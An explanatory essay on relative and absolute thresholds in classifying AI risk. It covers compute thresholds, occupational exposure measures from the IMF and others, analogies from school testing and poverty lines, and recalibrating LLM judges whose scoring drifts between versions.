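# Relative and Absolute Thresholds in Classifying AI Risk

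## What makes a threshold relative or absolute?

Labour economists sort occupations into classes of AI risk, regulators sort the computer runs that produce new AI models, and AI companies sort the models themselves. Every such scheme needs a threshold, which is the score at which the assigned class changes. An absolute threshold stays at a fixed point on the scale, whatever the other scores are. A relative threshold depends on a reference that can move, such as the median of a group or the largest model anyone has trained.

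A median rule counts a job as "exposed" to AI if it scores above the median job, while a halving rule counts it if AI can halve the time that most of its tasks take. Bookkeeping may be exposed under both rules, and the rules may even agree about every other job in a given year, but they provide different information. The median rule shows that bookkeeping ranks in the upper half of all jobs, even if AI is nearly useless for it. The halving rule shows that AI is useful for bookkeeping, but not whether it is more useful there than in other jobs. In a list of 800 occupations without ties, the median rule marks 400 as exposed however good or bad AI is, while the halving rule could mark any number from none to all 800.

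### The parts of a scheme

Any such scheme has four parts: the thing it classifies, the score, the cutoff, and the consequence of falling on one side of the cutoff. In the median rule, the thing classified is an occupation, the score is an estimate of how much of the work AI could do, and the cutoff is the 50th percentile (the midpoint when occupations are ranked by score). The consequence is usually only a label in a study. In a legal rule about large AI models, the thing classified is a model, the score is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, the cutoff might be 10^26 operations, and the consequence might be a duty to notify a government.

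"Relative" and "absolute" describe the cutoff, but a comparison can also slip in through the score. If a researcher rescales exposure so that the average occupation scores zero, "above zero" looks like a fixed point and is really a comparison with the average. (If the researcher calculates that average once, from one year's data, and keeps it, the zero does stay put. What matters is whether anyone recalculates it.)

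### What the cutoff can refer to

Most cutoffs in AI risk schemes refer to one of seven things, or a mixture of them. The rules in the middle column are simplified examples.

| Reference | A rule of this kind | What moves the bar |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed point on the scale | More than 10^26 training operations | Only a decision to rewrite the rule |
| The rest of the group | Exposure above the median occupation | Changes in the other scores |
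| The current frontier | At least a tenth of the largest training run so far | A larger run |
| A named past year | Half the time the task took with the tools of 2021 | Nothing, if good records of that year exist |
| Rival products | More help to an attacker than models on the market already give | A competitor's release |
| Human ability | As good as an experienced specialist | Changes in human skill, or in the tools the specialist may use |
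| A developer's own earlier models | A marked jump over the company's last release | The company's next release |

The word "frontier" can mean the most capable models at a given time or the largest training runs, and the two may differ. A small, easily missed change in wording can also turn a fixed definition into a moving one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that an official British definition once covered systems that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", and that a 2024 version dropped the word "today's". Read literally, the older wording ties the frontier to the date of the document, while the newer wording lets it rise as better models appear.

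A fixed-date baseline, or comparison with a named past year, works almost like an absolute threshold in practice, because the past year does not change. It looks relative because it refers to something outside the scale. Suppose a task took ten hours with the tools of 2021. "Half the 2021 time" then means five hours in every later year, regardless of improvements in rival tools or in other occupations. If the baseline is instead "the year before", the threshold can change every year. If the task falls from ten hours to five and then to four, the last drop fails a halving test against the year before, although four hours still meets the 2021 threshold.

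The "almost" is needed because the 2021 baseline can be hard to establish. Somebody must have measured the ten hours in 2021 or must now reconstruct them from people who work differently, and tasks that did not exist in 2021 have no baseline at all. The halving rule for bookkeeping also depends on an unstated baseline, because "half the time" doesn't specify half of what. If the comparison is with a bookkeeper using the software of a stated year, the threshold stays fixed. If it is with a bookkeeper using current tools, which may already include last year's AI, each new system has to halve the time again.

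### Ranks and standards in school testing

The psychologist Robert Glaser drew this distinction for educational tests in a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*. He separated norm-referenced measures, which compare a pupil with other pupils, from criterion-referenced measures, which "depend on an absolute standard of quality" (quoted in Livingston, 1980, *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*). Maryland Public Schools' *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* explains that in a criterion-referenced test, the tester sets the score for each proficiency level in advance, and any percentage of pupils can fall at each level. A pass mark at the 50th percentile instead fixes the percentage of pupils who pass, and the score required depends on how the pupils perform.

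Glaser's "criterion", though, originally referred to a scale of behaviour rather than a pass mark, according to Glass (1976) in *Standards and Criteria*. The scale ran from no proficiency to perfect performance, and each score on it would describe what a pupil can do. The idea of a minimum acceptable performance came mainly from Robert Mager's 1962 book on instructional objectives. Later writers conflated the two, until "criterion" commonly meant the cutoff. Glass objected to the cutoff but not the scale, because in Glass's view nobody knew how to set a cutoff except arbitrarily.

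Some pass marks that looked absolute were in fact set relative to other students' scores. California set the mark for its high school proficiency examination at the 50th percentile of graduating seniors. Arizona required a reading score of "9.0 grade-equivalent units", which the test's makers had defined as the median score of ninth-graders in September, though it sounds like a level of reading.

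A pass mark that refers to no group can still depend heavily on the method used to set it. Glass describes an experiment in which eight judges used two respectable methods to set a minimum standard for the same 180-question professional examination. The standard was 69% of questions correct under one method and 46% under the other. Assuming a roughly normal spread of scores around an average of half the questions right, Glass estimated that 7% of candidates would meet the higher standard and 63% the lower. The 23-point gap between the standards does not depend on that assumption, unlike the pass rates.

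A threshold set as a test score, such as 80% on an AI benchmark, is fixed only while the questions stay the same. On one reading test, 56% of second-graders could pick out the word "firm" and 88% could pick out "girl", although both questions tested the same narrow skill. Eight out of ten correct would be a much harder standard on questions like "firm" than on questions like "girl".

W. James Popham's early writing did much to conflate the scale with the pass mark. He later argued, on New Learning Online's *Popham on the Types of Test* page, that "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" strictly speaking describe interpretations of how pupils did, not the tests themselves. A school district can build a test to show what pupils know, collect results for several years, and then use the same results to rank them. Similarly, one set of exposure scores can be classified with both a median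 cutoff and a fixed one.

### Poverty lines

The two kinds of threshold led to a sharper argument in the measurement of poverty, where they gave opposite results. In the lecture *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983), the economist Amartya Sen recalls three surveys of the English city of York. By one unchanged standard, the share of the working-class population in poverty fell from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in the survey published in 1951. The sociologist Peter Townsend then applied a more generous line, 40% above the basic national assistance scale plus rent, and found about one Briton in seven in poverty in 1960. Townsend later argued that the necessities of life change with society, so the line should rise with average incomes.

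Sen accepted that the old standard had led to complacency but thought a purely relative line failed to track poverty itself. Under such a line, "gains shared by all tend to get discounted", and a general collapse might not show up either. In the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger was so widespread that a measure of relative position could have missed it. Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, cites Ireland in the 1990s, where the incomes of the poorest grew during a boom but more slowly than other incomes, and the measured poverty rate rose.

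Some relative thresholds always select the same share of cases, while for others the share depends on the distribution. There is always someone in the bottom tenth of incomes, but there may be nobody below 60% of the median. Sen makes this point in passing, and it also applies to AI. A cutoff at the median occupation always marks about half the list, whereas a cutoff at a tenth of the largest training run marks however many models reach it.

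Sen's answer was that the dispute had confused two scales. He held that poverty is "an absolute notion in the space of capabilities" but often a relative one in the space of goods. ("Capabilities" here means what a person is able to do, not what an AI model can do.) His example, from Adam Smith, is being able to appear in public without shame. A labourer in ancient Greece could do this without a linen shirt, but a labourer in eighteenth-century Europe could not. The requirement stayed the same, but meeting it took more goods. A threshold can therefore stay fixed on the scale that matters while the corresponding level on the scale people can measure changes.

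Townsend's 1985 reply, as Dunn reports it, conceded nothing. Townsend argued that society and the state keep "manufacturing" new needs while they allocate the resources to meet them, which seems to imply that new needs cancel out a gain that everyone shares. Dunn finds the same reasoning in an 1843 passage by Wilhelm Schulz, who wrote that if a country's output per head rises by a third and a worker's pay stays the same, the worker has become a third poorer. (Dunn suggests Schulz may have meant a quarter, since the pay falls to three-quarters of its old ratio to output.) Surveys give little support to the idea that needs keep pace with income. Across the countries Dunn reviews, people's ideas of what counts as a necessity do depend on the society around them, but they do not rise in proportion to average income. Dunn recommends publishing relative and absolute poverty figures together.

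The choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends on whether the harm people care about changes with the reference point. The danger from an AI hacking tool, for example, depends partly on the tools defenders have, so a threshold that rises as defences improve may track a constant level of harm. But instructions for making a lethal pathogen do not become less lethal when other models improve, so a relative threshold for them needs some other justification.

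Sen also warned against basing the cutoff on the action it triggers. British researchers often drew the poverty line at the level of state benefit, so a government that raised the benefit increased the number of people counted as poor, and one that cut it could report less poverty. A rule for AI models would have the same flaw if an agency classified fewer models as risky just because it lacked the staff to inspect them.

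### Three things that AI schemes score

Occupational exposure is an estimate of the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Researchers typically break each occupation into tasks or abilities, have people or an AI model rate each one, and combine the ratings into a score for the whole job. The score reflects what is technically possible, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses AI. A high score can be followed by job losses, higher output per worker or no visible change.

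Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers usually give in FLOP (floating-point operations). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that it is a total, not a speed. One Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. The total also depends on which work is counted. The European Union's AI Act suggests including work that improves a model after its main training run, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only the main run.

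Frontier safety frameworks are policies in which AI developers link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all of them set thresholds in advance for when a model needs closer inspection or stronger protection. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. They could define these thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, or by other factors.

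### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure and what they can be used for. A compute threshold measures the operations used in training. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, that triggers safeguards when a model has it or when the developer cannot rule it out. A risk threshold sets a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries have long used risk thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

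Compute, capability and risk thresholds differ in how directly they measure potential harm. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but neither relationship is reliable. A large model may be harmless, and a dangerous ability may do little damage if malicious users can't get at the model or if society has prepared its defences. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for decisions, but nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a company that must stay under a number has a reason to produce low estimates. They advise companies to decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to help choose the capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those.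 A company that doesn't first decide how much risk is acceptable, they argue, may consider only whether an ability could cause a disaster and ignore how likely the disaster is, which can make the threshold too strict.

That classification concerns the score and does not determine whether the cutoff is relative or absolute. A compute threshold can be set at 10^26 operations or at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run. A capability threshold can be defined by a specific ability or by whether a model exceeds its rivals. Risk thresholds vary in the same way. The aviation figure is a fixed probability, but the example Koessler and colleagues give for AI limits how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood of a costly cyberattack. The size of that increase depends on whether the baseline is a world without AI, the world in a named year, or a world in which rival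 models are already on sale.

A regulator also cannot keep the thresholds for compute, capability and risk all fixed at once. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold over time. If the operations needed for a given ability halve, a compute threshold meant to track that ability must halve too. Stronger social defences are a reason to raise the threshold, because a society that copes better with attacks can tolerate more capable models at the same level of risk. As with Smith's linen shirt, somebody has to choose which scale to fix the threshold on, and the cutoffs on the other scales then have to move.

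## What happens to each kind of threshold when all scores rise?

If AI improves at every kind of work at once, absolute and relative thresholds lead to different conclusions about what changed, and either conclusion can mislead. In an invented example, ten occupations start with exposure scores of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40, 45 and 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. AI then improves three times, raising every score by 15 points each time, so the final scores run from 50 to 100. Real scores may rise less evenly, but an even rise keeps the arithmetic simple. The table shows how many occupations each rule would class as exposed.

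| Rule | At the start | After one improvement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 50 or more | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| The top half of the current list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Above the current average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| At least half the current top score | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Above the starting median of 27.5, kept fixed | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

When scores are round numbers, including or excluding the boundary score can change the count. If the first rule were "more than 50", its counts would be 1, 3, 6 and 9.

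### Why the counts differ

If X is the score of an occupation picked at random from the list and c is a fixed bar, the share of occupations that pass is P(X ≥ c), the probability that X is at least c. (If the rule requires a score above c, the share is P(X > c).) If every score rises by d points, the share becomes P(X + d ≥ c), which is the same as P(X ≥ c − d). Raising all scores by 15 therefore has the same effect as lowering the bar from 50 to 35. Three more occupations pass because their scores of 35, 40 and 45 were within 15 points of the bar. The change in the count depends on how many occupations were just below the bar as well as on how much AI improved.

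American states have the same problem when they report the percentage of pupils above a "proficient" mark. Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, explains that when most scores bunch around one peak and the whole distribution moves up, pupils cross the mark fastest while the peak is near it. A different mark would show a different trend. Between 2003 and 2005, Arizona's fourth-grade reading results on NAEP, the national assessment, either improved by 1 percentage point or worsened by 2, depending on which of three official marks one used. (A uniform rise can't produce that reversal. The distribution must also have changed shape.)

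A percentile rule depends only on ranks. An occupation is in the top half of the list if fewer than five others score higher. If the scores change but their order doesn't, each occupation has as many others above it as before, so the top half stays the same. For example, the same five occupations remain in the top half whether we add 15 points to every score, double it, or square it.

Standardised scores erase a uniform rise too. To standardise, a researcher subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread:

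z = (score − average) / standard deviation

At the start, the average is 28 and the standard deviation is 15.2, so the top occupation has a standardised score of (55 − 28)/15.2, or about 1.8. After the first improvement, it scores 70 and the average is 43. The difference is still 27 and the standard deviation is unchanged, so the standardised score is still about 1.8. Standardised scores would also stay the same if every score grew by half, even though the gap between the top and bottom occupations would widen from 50 points to 75.

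Uneven stretching affects standardised scores. Suppose a researcher squares all ten starting scores. Their order stays the same, but the average of the squares is 1,015 and the occupation that started at 30 now has 900, so it falls from above average to below average while staying in the top half. This matters because nobody can be sure that the step from 20 to 30 on an exposure scale represents as much AI ability as the step from 70 to 80. Ho raises the same objection to comparing trends in average scores across different tests.

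When every score rises by 15 points, a threshold set at half the top score rises by only 7.5, so more occupations pass. If every score were instead multiplied by the same number, the threshold would rise in proportion and the number of occupations that pass would stay at 5. The second case is more relevant to training compute, which tends to grow by multiples.

### Saturation, clusters and lost labels

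After the third improvement, all ten occupations pass the bar of 50. The threshold is now saturated, which means that nearly all cases have passed it and it no longer distinguishes between them. Further progress cannot add to the count. The fixed starting median saturates sooner. Its count reaches 10 after the second improvement and stays there after the third, although every score rises by another 15 points.

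Scores can also reach the top of the scale. If the maximum is 100, a fourth improvement would leave three occupations tied at 100, and three further improvements would leave all ten there, so nobody could tell which five were the top half. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in a software organisation, reports something close to this. It scored people's reported use of AI from 0 to 5, and 60 of the 98 interview records had a score of 5. The median was therefore 5, with 61% of records at the median and none above it, so a median rule could not have split the group in half.

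Scores clustered just under the bar cause a different error. If the six occupations between 20 and 45 in the starting list were all at 49 instead, one occupation would still pass the bar of 50. Raising every score by one point would then bring the count to seven, which took a 30-point rise in the original list. Someone who saw only the counts before and after could not tell whether scores had risen by 1 point or 30.

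A fixed threshold distorts comparisons between groups even more. Suppose the five occupations with the lowest scores are manual and the other five are office jobs. The average office job scores 26 points more than the average manual job at every stage, because all ten rise together. But the share of office jobs at 50 or more goes from 20% to 80%, 100% and 100%, while the share of manual jobs goes from 0% to 0%, 40% and 100%. The gap is 20 percentage points, then 80, then 60, then zero. A reader might conclude that AI advanced mainly in office work at first and in manual work later, although its progress was even throughout. *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories* (Ho and Reardon, 2012) describes the same distortion in gaps between groups of pupils. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, the gap in pass rates is largest when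 the pass mark is midway between the two peaks, and it shrinks towards zero as the mark moves towards either extreme.

With a relative threshold, a label can move in the opposite direction from the score. Suppose the occupation at 30 gains only 5 points in the first improvement while the other nine each gain 15. Its score rises to 35 because AI can now do more of the job, but the occupation that started at 25 now scores 40 and replaces it in the top half. The first occupation's label therefore drops from "high" to "low."

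A label can change even when no score does. If researchers drop the three lowest-scoring occupations from the starting list, the median rises from 27.5 to 35, and the occupation at 30 falls out of the top half. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025) gives a real example, in which the top 27% of students on a physics test were classed as high scorers and the bottom 27% as low scorers. A student with 29 points would have been between the two cutoffs in one group of test-takers, a low scorer in another, and on the edge of the high scorers in a third.

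### When the rater changes

Scores also change when a different rater assigns them, which is known as rater drift. Suppose AI has not improved, but a new, more lenient rater gives every occupation 15 extra points. Four occupations now score 50 or more instead of one, just as they would after a real improvement, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. The top half stays the same because every occupation keeps its rank. Classifying by rank therefore removes the effect of a uniformly lenient rater, but it also hides real progress that raises all scores equally.

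This problem arises in practice because researchers now often use language models as raters, and the models get replaced. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe scored them 189 points below. All 12 agreed with the human ranking to a similar degree, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking correlations could not have distinguished the lenient models from the severe ones. But with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human scores and failed under one of the harsher models.

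Replacing a model with its successor had large effects too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, so if a school had switched, its pupils' writing would have seemed to get much worse. Of the five replacements Sunkavalli tested, three made the grading harsher and two made it more lenient, so one can't correct for the change by assuming that newer models are stricter.

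But real raters seldom differ by a constant amount, which limits the protection that ranks give. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. The main change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was a fairly general shift towards leniency. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The newer Mistral model wrote a specific justification for each proposal and then gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

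Each time a new version of the model replaced the old one, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of this change was noise, since the same model picks a somewhat different top 30% when it scores everything twice, but switching versions added 12 to 35 percentage points beyond the noise. A percentile rule would therefore have labeled the same number of proposals "high" after each switch, but many of them would have been different proposals.

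### Keeping an old reference group

One remedy is to use a baseline fixed at one date, such as the starting median of 27.5. A finer version standardises every later round using the starting average of 28 and standard deviation of 15.2. The average standardised score is then 0 at the start and about 1, 2 and 3 after the three improvements. It keeps rising even after every occupation has passed the starting median.

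*The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) describes how the makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, moved to a fixed reference group. From 1926 to 1939, they rescaled the results of every sitting to an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, so a stronger group of candidates could not produce a higher average. When the test began to run twice a year, candidates who took it with the stronger group were at a disadvantage. From 1941, the makers used that April's verbal candidates, slightly more than 10,000 people, as the permanent reference. The average then fell from 501 in 1941 to 476 in 1951 and about 425 by 1980, whereas the old method would have kept it at 500.

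But a fixed reference group becomes less representative of later test takers. The candidates of 1941 were mostly applying to a small set of prestigious eastern colleges, while those of 1990 were a much broader population with an average verbal score of 422. Many people who used the scores still believed that 500 was average. In 1995 the College Board, which runs the test, replaced the old reference group with about a million students from 1990. The conversion didn't change anyone's rank. A quarter of the 1990 students had scored 500 or more on the old verbal scale, and half did on the new one. A college that kept a minimum verbal score of 500 would have relaxed its standard from the top quarter to the top half. Anyone who changes a scale also has to convert the fixed thresholds on it.

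### Linking old scores to new ones

A frozen reference is useful only if later scores can be placed on the same scale. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) states the difficulty for test questions that researchers calibrate separately in each period: the answers determine each period's scale only up to its zero point and its unit. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same two respects. To convert between them, one needs the temperatures of at least two things on both scales. If the relation is a straight line,

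old-scale score = A × new-scale score + B

and the cases with scores on both scales, called anchors, supply A and B. In school testing the anchors are usually questions that appear in both versions of a test. They can also be test-takers who sit both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models in that role, because the same models can answer every question in a benchmark, which is rarely feasible with people.

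In the ten-occupation example, suppose AI's first improvement is worth 15 points and a new rater also gives 10 points too many. Every score rises by 25, and six occupations pass the bar of 50 when only four should. Researchers could separate the two causes by keeping some cases whose true score cannot change, such as work that an AI system produced in the first round, and asking the new rater to score them again. If those scores rise by 10, the new rater is 10 points more lenient. Subtracting 10 from each occupation's new score leaves the real gain of 15, and four occupations pass. The occupations themselves would be poor cases to use for this check, because how much of their work AI can do may have changed.

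*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this logic to companies that use an AI model, the judge, to monitor the quality of a product. The anchors are fixed items that humans have scored. Changes in the product don't affect these items, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge has changed. In the paper's main test of an unannounced change of judge, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 runs.

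Anchors also removed most of the false decline in the essay experiment. Sunkavalli calibrated each version of Claude Sonnet on 100 essays with human scores, which reduced the spurious fall of 133 points to almost zero on average, with an error of no more than 13 points in 95% of trials. The correction was much less complete for individual essays. For the harsh model at the 600-point pass mark, calibration cut the share of misclassified essays from 57% to 26%.

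Linking fails when the formula doesn't match how the scales differ. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compares results from seven AI systems on both versions of a test by the research organisation METR. The test rates systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. On a logarithmic scale, the line linking the versions has a slope of about 1.2 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. Adding a constant to the old logarithmic results would therefore not convert them properly. The slope is also quite uncertain because it is based on only seven systems.

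Zhang and Yang found that, for Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in how the scores of individual proposals had changed. If two proposals had the same old score and now have different ones, no formula based only on the old score can get both right. And if a judge gives nearly everything the same score, no conversion can recover the differences between proposals. They suggest checking a new judge with about 200 anchor scorings before it takes over. If the new judge's scores have bunched together, researchers should not use it. If it has reordered the cases, they should score everything again or keep the old judge. If it has only shifted the scale, they can recalibrate.

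AI benchmarks need linking because individual benchmarks saturate quickly, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes. The paper puts many of them on one scale by using the pattern of results across models. Someone still has to choose the scale's zero and unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). For its own scale, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) first fits a set of anchor benchmarks and holds them fixed, so that newer benchmarks with few results can't distort the link between generations of models.

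### Reporting the whole distribution

Many of these errors arise because a study reduces a list of scores to a single count. Publishing all the scores, or at least the counts at several bars, lets readers see changes that a count at one bar would miss. In the ten-occupation example, the first improvement adds three occupations at a bar of 30, three at a bar of 50 and none at a bar of 80. The third improvement adds none at 30, three at 50 and three at 80. Together, these counts suggest a general rise moving up the scale, a pattern that no single count could show.

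*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* gives the number of people at each score from 0 to 5, so readers can try other definitions of a frequent user. A cutoff of 3 includes 78.6% of the records, a cutoff of 4 includes 68.4%, and a cutoff of 5 includes 61.2%. Raising the cutoff from 3 to 5 lowers the share only from 97% to 91% in one set of 33 records, but from 69% to 46% in the other set of 65. The two sets came from interview forms with different wording, so the same score may not mean the same thing in both.

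For studies that need a single figure for change, Ho recommends the probability that a randomly chosen score from the later round is higher than one from the earlier round, which doesn't depend on any cutoff. A value of 50% means no overall change. For the ten occupations, counting ties as half, the probability is 74.5% after one improvement, 91% after two and 98.5% after three, each compared with the starting list. Like a percentile rule, this measure uses only the order of the scores, so stretching the scale in both rounds doesn't affect it. But it compares scores between rounds, so it does reflect a general rise. Both rounds must be on the same scale, and a lenient new rater would inflate the result.

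Readers can estimate Ho's measure without individual scores if a study reports the share of scores above enough cutoffs. One cutoff is too few, and Ho left out states that reported fewer than three. Ho and Reardon developed methods for making this estimate because American states often published only the percentage of pupils in each category. In 2007, only about half the states made available the averages and standard deviations needed to compare black and white pupils.

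## How do labour studies decide which jobs count as exposed to AI?

Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Gen-AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff note, that almost 40% of the world's jobs are exposed to AI. An American study from 2023 found that 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% had at least half. In 2025 the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) counted about 25% of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies set their cutoffs in different ways.

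### The score behind the IMF's figures

The IMF started from a score that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023), in *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an earlier IMF paper, explain how it works. Felten, Raj and Seamans took ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. A crowd of raters judged how closely each application relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for instance, has a rating of 0.89 for translation and 0.37 for image recognition. The sum of an ability's ten ratings is its exposure, A. An occupation's score is then a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

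score = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I)

Here L is how common the ability is in that occupation and I is how important it is to the work. Both come from O\*NET, a US government database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations. If a job needed only two abilities, with exposures of 6 and 2 and weights (L × I) of 3 and 1, it would score (6 × 3 + 2 × 1)/4 = 5.

The formula measures relatedness, not how well an application works or how much time it saves, so a score of 5 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other jobs. Pizzinelli and colleagues call the score a measure of relative exposure that is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the absolute number of exposed workers, and they thought it unwise to attempt one while AI was changing so fast.

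Pizzinelli and colleagues added a second score for complementarity, AI's potential to support the people in an occupation rather than replace them. It combines 11 O\*NET descriptions of working conditions, such as the consequences of an error and responsibility for other people's health, with the amount of education and training the job requires. They sorted these into six components and took the plain average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hand cutters and trimmers have the lowest score, 0.31, and oral surgeons the highest, 0.78. They reason that a society will be slower to let AI work unsupervised where mistakes are grave. They chose the 11 conditions by judgement, and they accept that the score may become less useful as people come to trust AI more.

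One can use the second score to discount the first:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (complementarity − 0.31))

After the adjustment, an oral surgeon keeps 53% of the original exposure score, an occupation with the median complementarity of 0.58 keeps 73%, and a hand cutter keeps all of it. The adjustment is also relative, because it compares every occupation with the one that has the least complementarity.

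The IMF's headline figures use the original exposure and complementarity scores rather than the adjusted score, and split each at its median to produce four groups. Lawyers and judges are above both medians. Telemarketers are about as exposed as lawyers but have low complementarity, which puts them in the group that Pizzinelli and colleagues consider most at risk of replacement. Dishwashers are below both medians. Cazzaniga and colleagues merge the two low-exposure groups, reasoning that complementarity matters little where AI has few uses.

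### Which occupations the median splits

The IMF's medians are taken across occupation titles, and each title counts once, however many people work in it. Pizzinelli and colleagues use American titles to set the medians, and when they compare countries they rank the titles of the international classification. The published shares fit this reading. Almost 70% of British workers are in occupations above the exposure median, compared with about 60% of American workers, 41% of Brazilians and 26% of Indians. If the median were taken across each country's workers, about half the workers in every country would be above it.

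To get a country's figure, the IMF adds up the shares of its workers who are in occupations above the exposure line. Cazzaniga and colleagues then average across countries, giving more weight to those with more people of working age:

| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Total high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
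| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

The differences come from the mix of jobs. Professionals, managers and clerks are mostly above the exposure line, while farm workers and labourers are mostly below it. The method gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so it assumes that clerks in Malawi need the same abilities for their work as clerks in Denmark.

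Cazzaniga and colleagues used 72 broad occupation groups for the worldwide comparison of 142 countries, and a finer list of 436 for most of the countries they studied in detail. They don't specify whether the worldwide threshold is the median of the 72 groups or of a longer list. The choice could matter because a broad group averages over unlike jobs and may put some of them on the wrong side of the threshold. This may have happened with surgeons, who are below the exposure median in the 2023 paper but among the high-exposure occupations in the 2024 note. The international classification puts surgeons in one group with other specialist doctors, so a change of list may explain the difference.

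### Why equal progress would leave 60%, 40% and 26% unchanged

Suppose AI became more relevant to every human ability by the same amount, c. Writing w for the combined weight L × I, each occupation's new score would be

Σ ((A + c) × w) / Σ w = Σ (A × w) / Σ w + c

Raising both exposures by 2 lifts the two-ability job's score from 5 to (8 × 3 + 4 × 1)/4 = 7. Every other occupation's score also rises by 2, and so does the median, so no occupation crosses the median. The IMF would publish the same three percentages.

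Progress in AI might not affect the score at all. Translation software doesn't become more closely related to oral comprehension by making fewer mistakes, so a crowd of raters could give the same answers after a decade of improvement. The percentages would change if workers moved between occupations. If farm workers in a low-income country became clerks, the country's share of exposed jobs would rise above 26% with no change in AI.

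The figures are therefore best read as a comparison of workforces. It is accurate to say that about 40% of the world's workers are in the more exposed half of occupations. In the United States, 68% of women and 51% of men are above the line, which reflects a difference in the jobs they do. Pizzinelli and colleagues also report higher cutoffs, such as the top fifth of titles by exposure. A workforce spread evenly over the titles would have 20% of its workers in that group. The share is about 40% in Britain, almost 30% in the United States, and fewer than 15% in Brazil, Colombia and South Africa.

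Cazzaniga and colleagues describe the low-exposure occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application". A median can't support that description, because half the occupations fall below it however much AI can do in them. In the same note, they warn that their measures offer "only a relative interpretation", but their summary gives 40% as the share of employment exposed to AI without that qualification.

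### The rule of halving task time

Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock took the other approach in 2023. They asked whether access to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time a person needs for a task by at least half without lowering the quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe the resulting scores as the dominant benchmark in this field. Each O\*NET task goes into one of four classes:

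| Class | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model can't halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone can halve it | 1 |
| E2 | Halving needs extra software built around the model | 0.5 |
| E3 | Halving needs the ability to handle images | 0.5 |

An occupation's exposure is the average weight of its tasks. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its exposure is (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.4.

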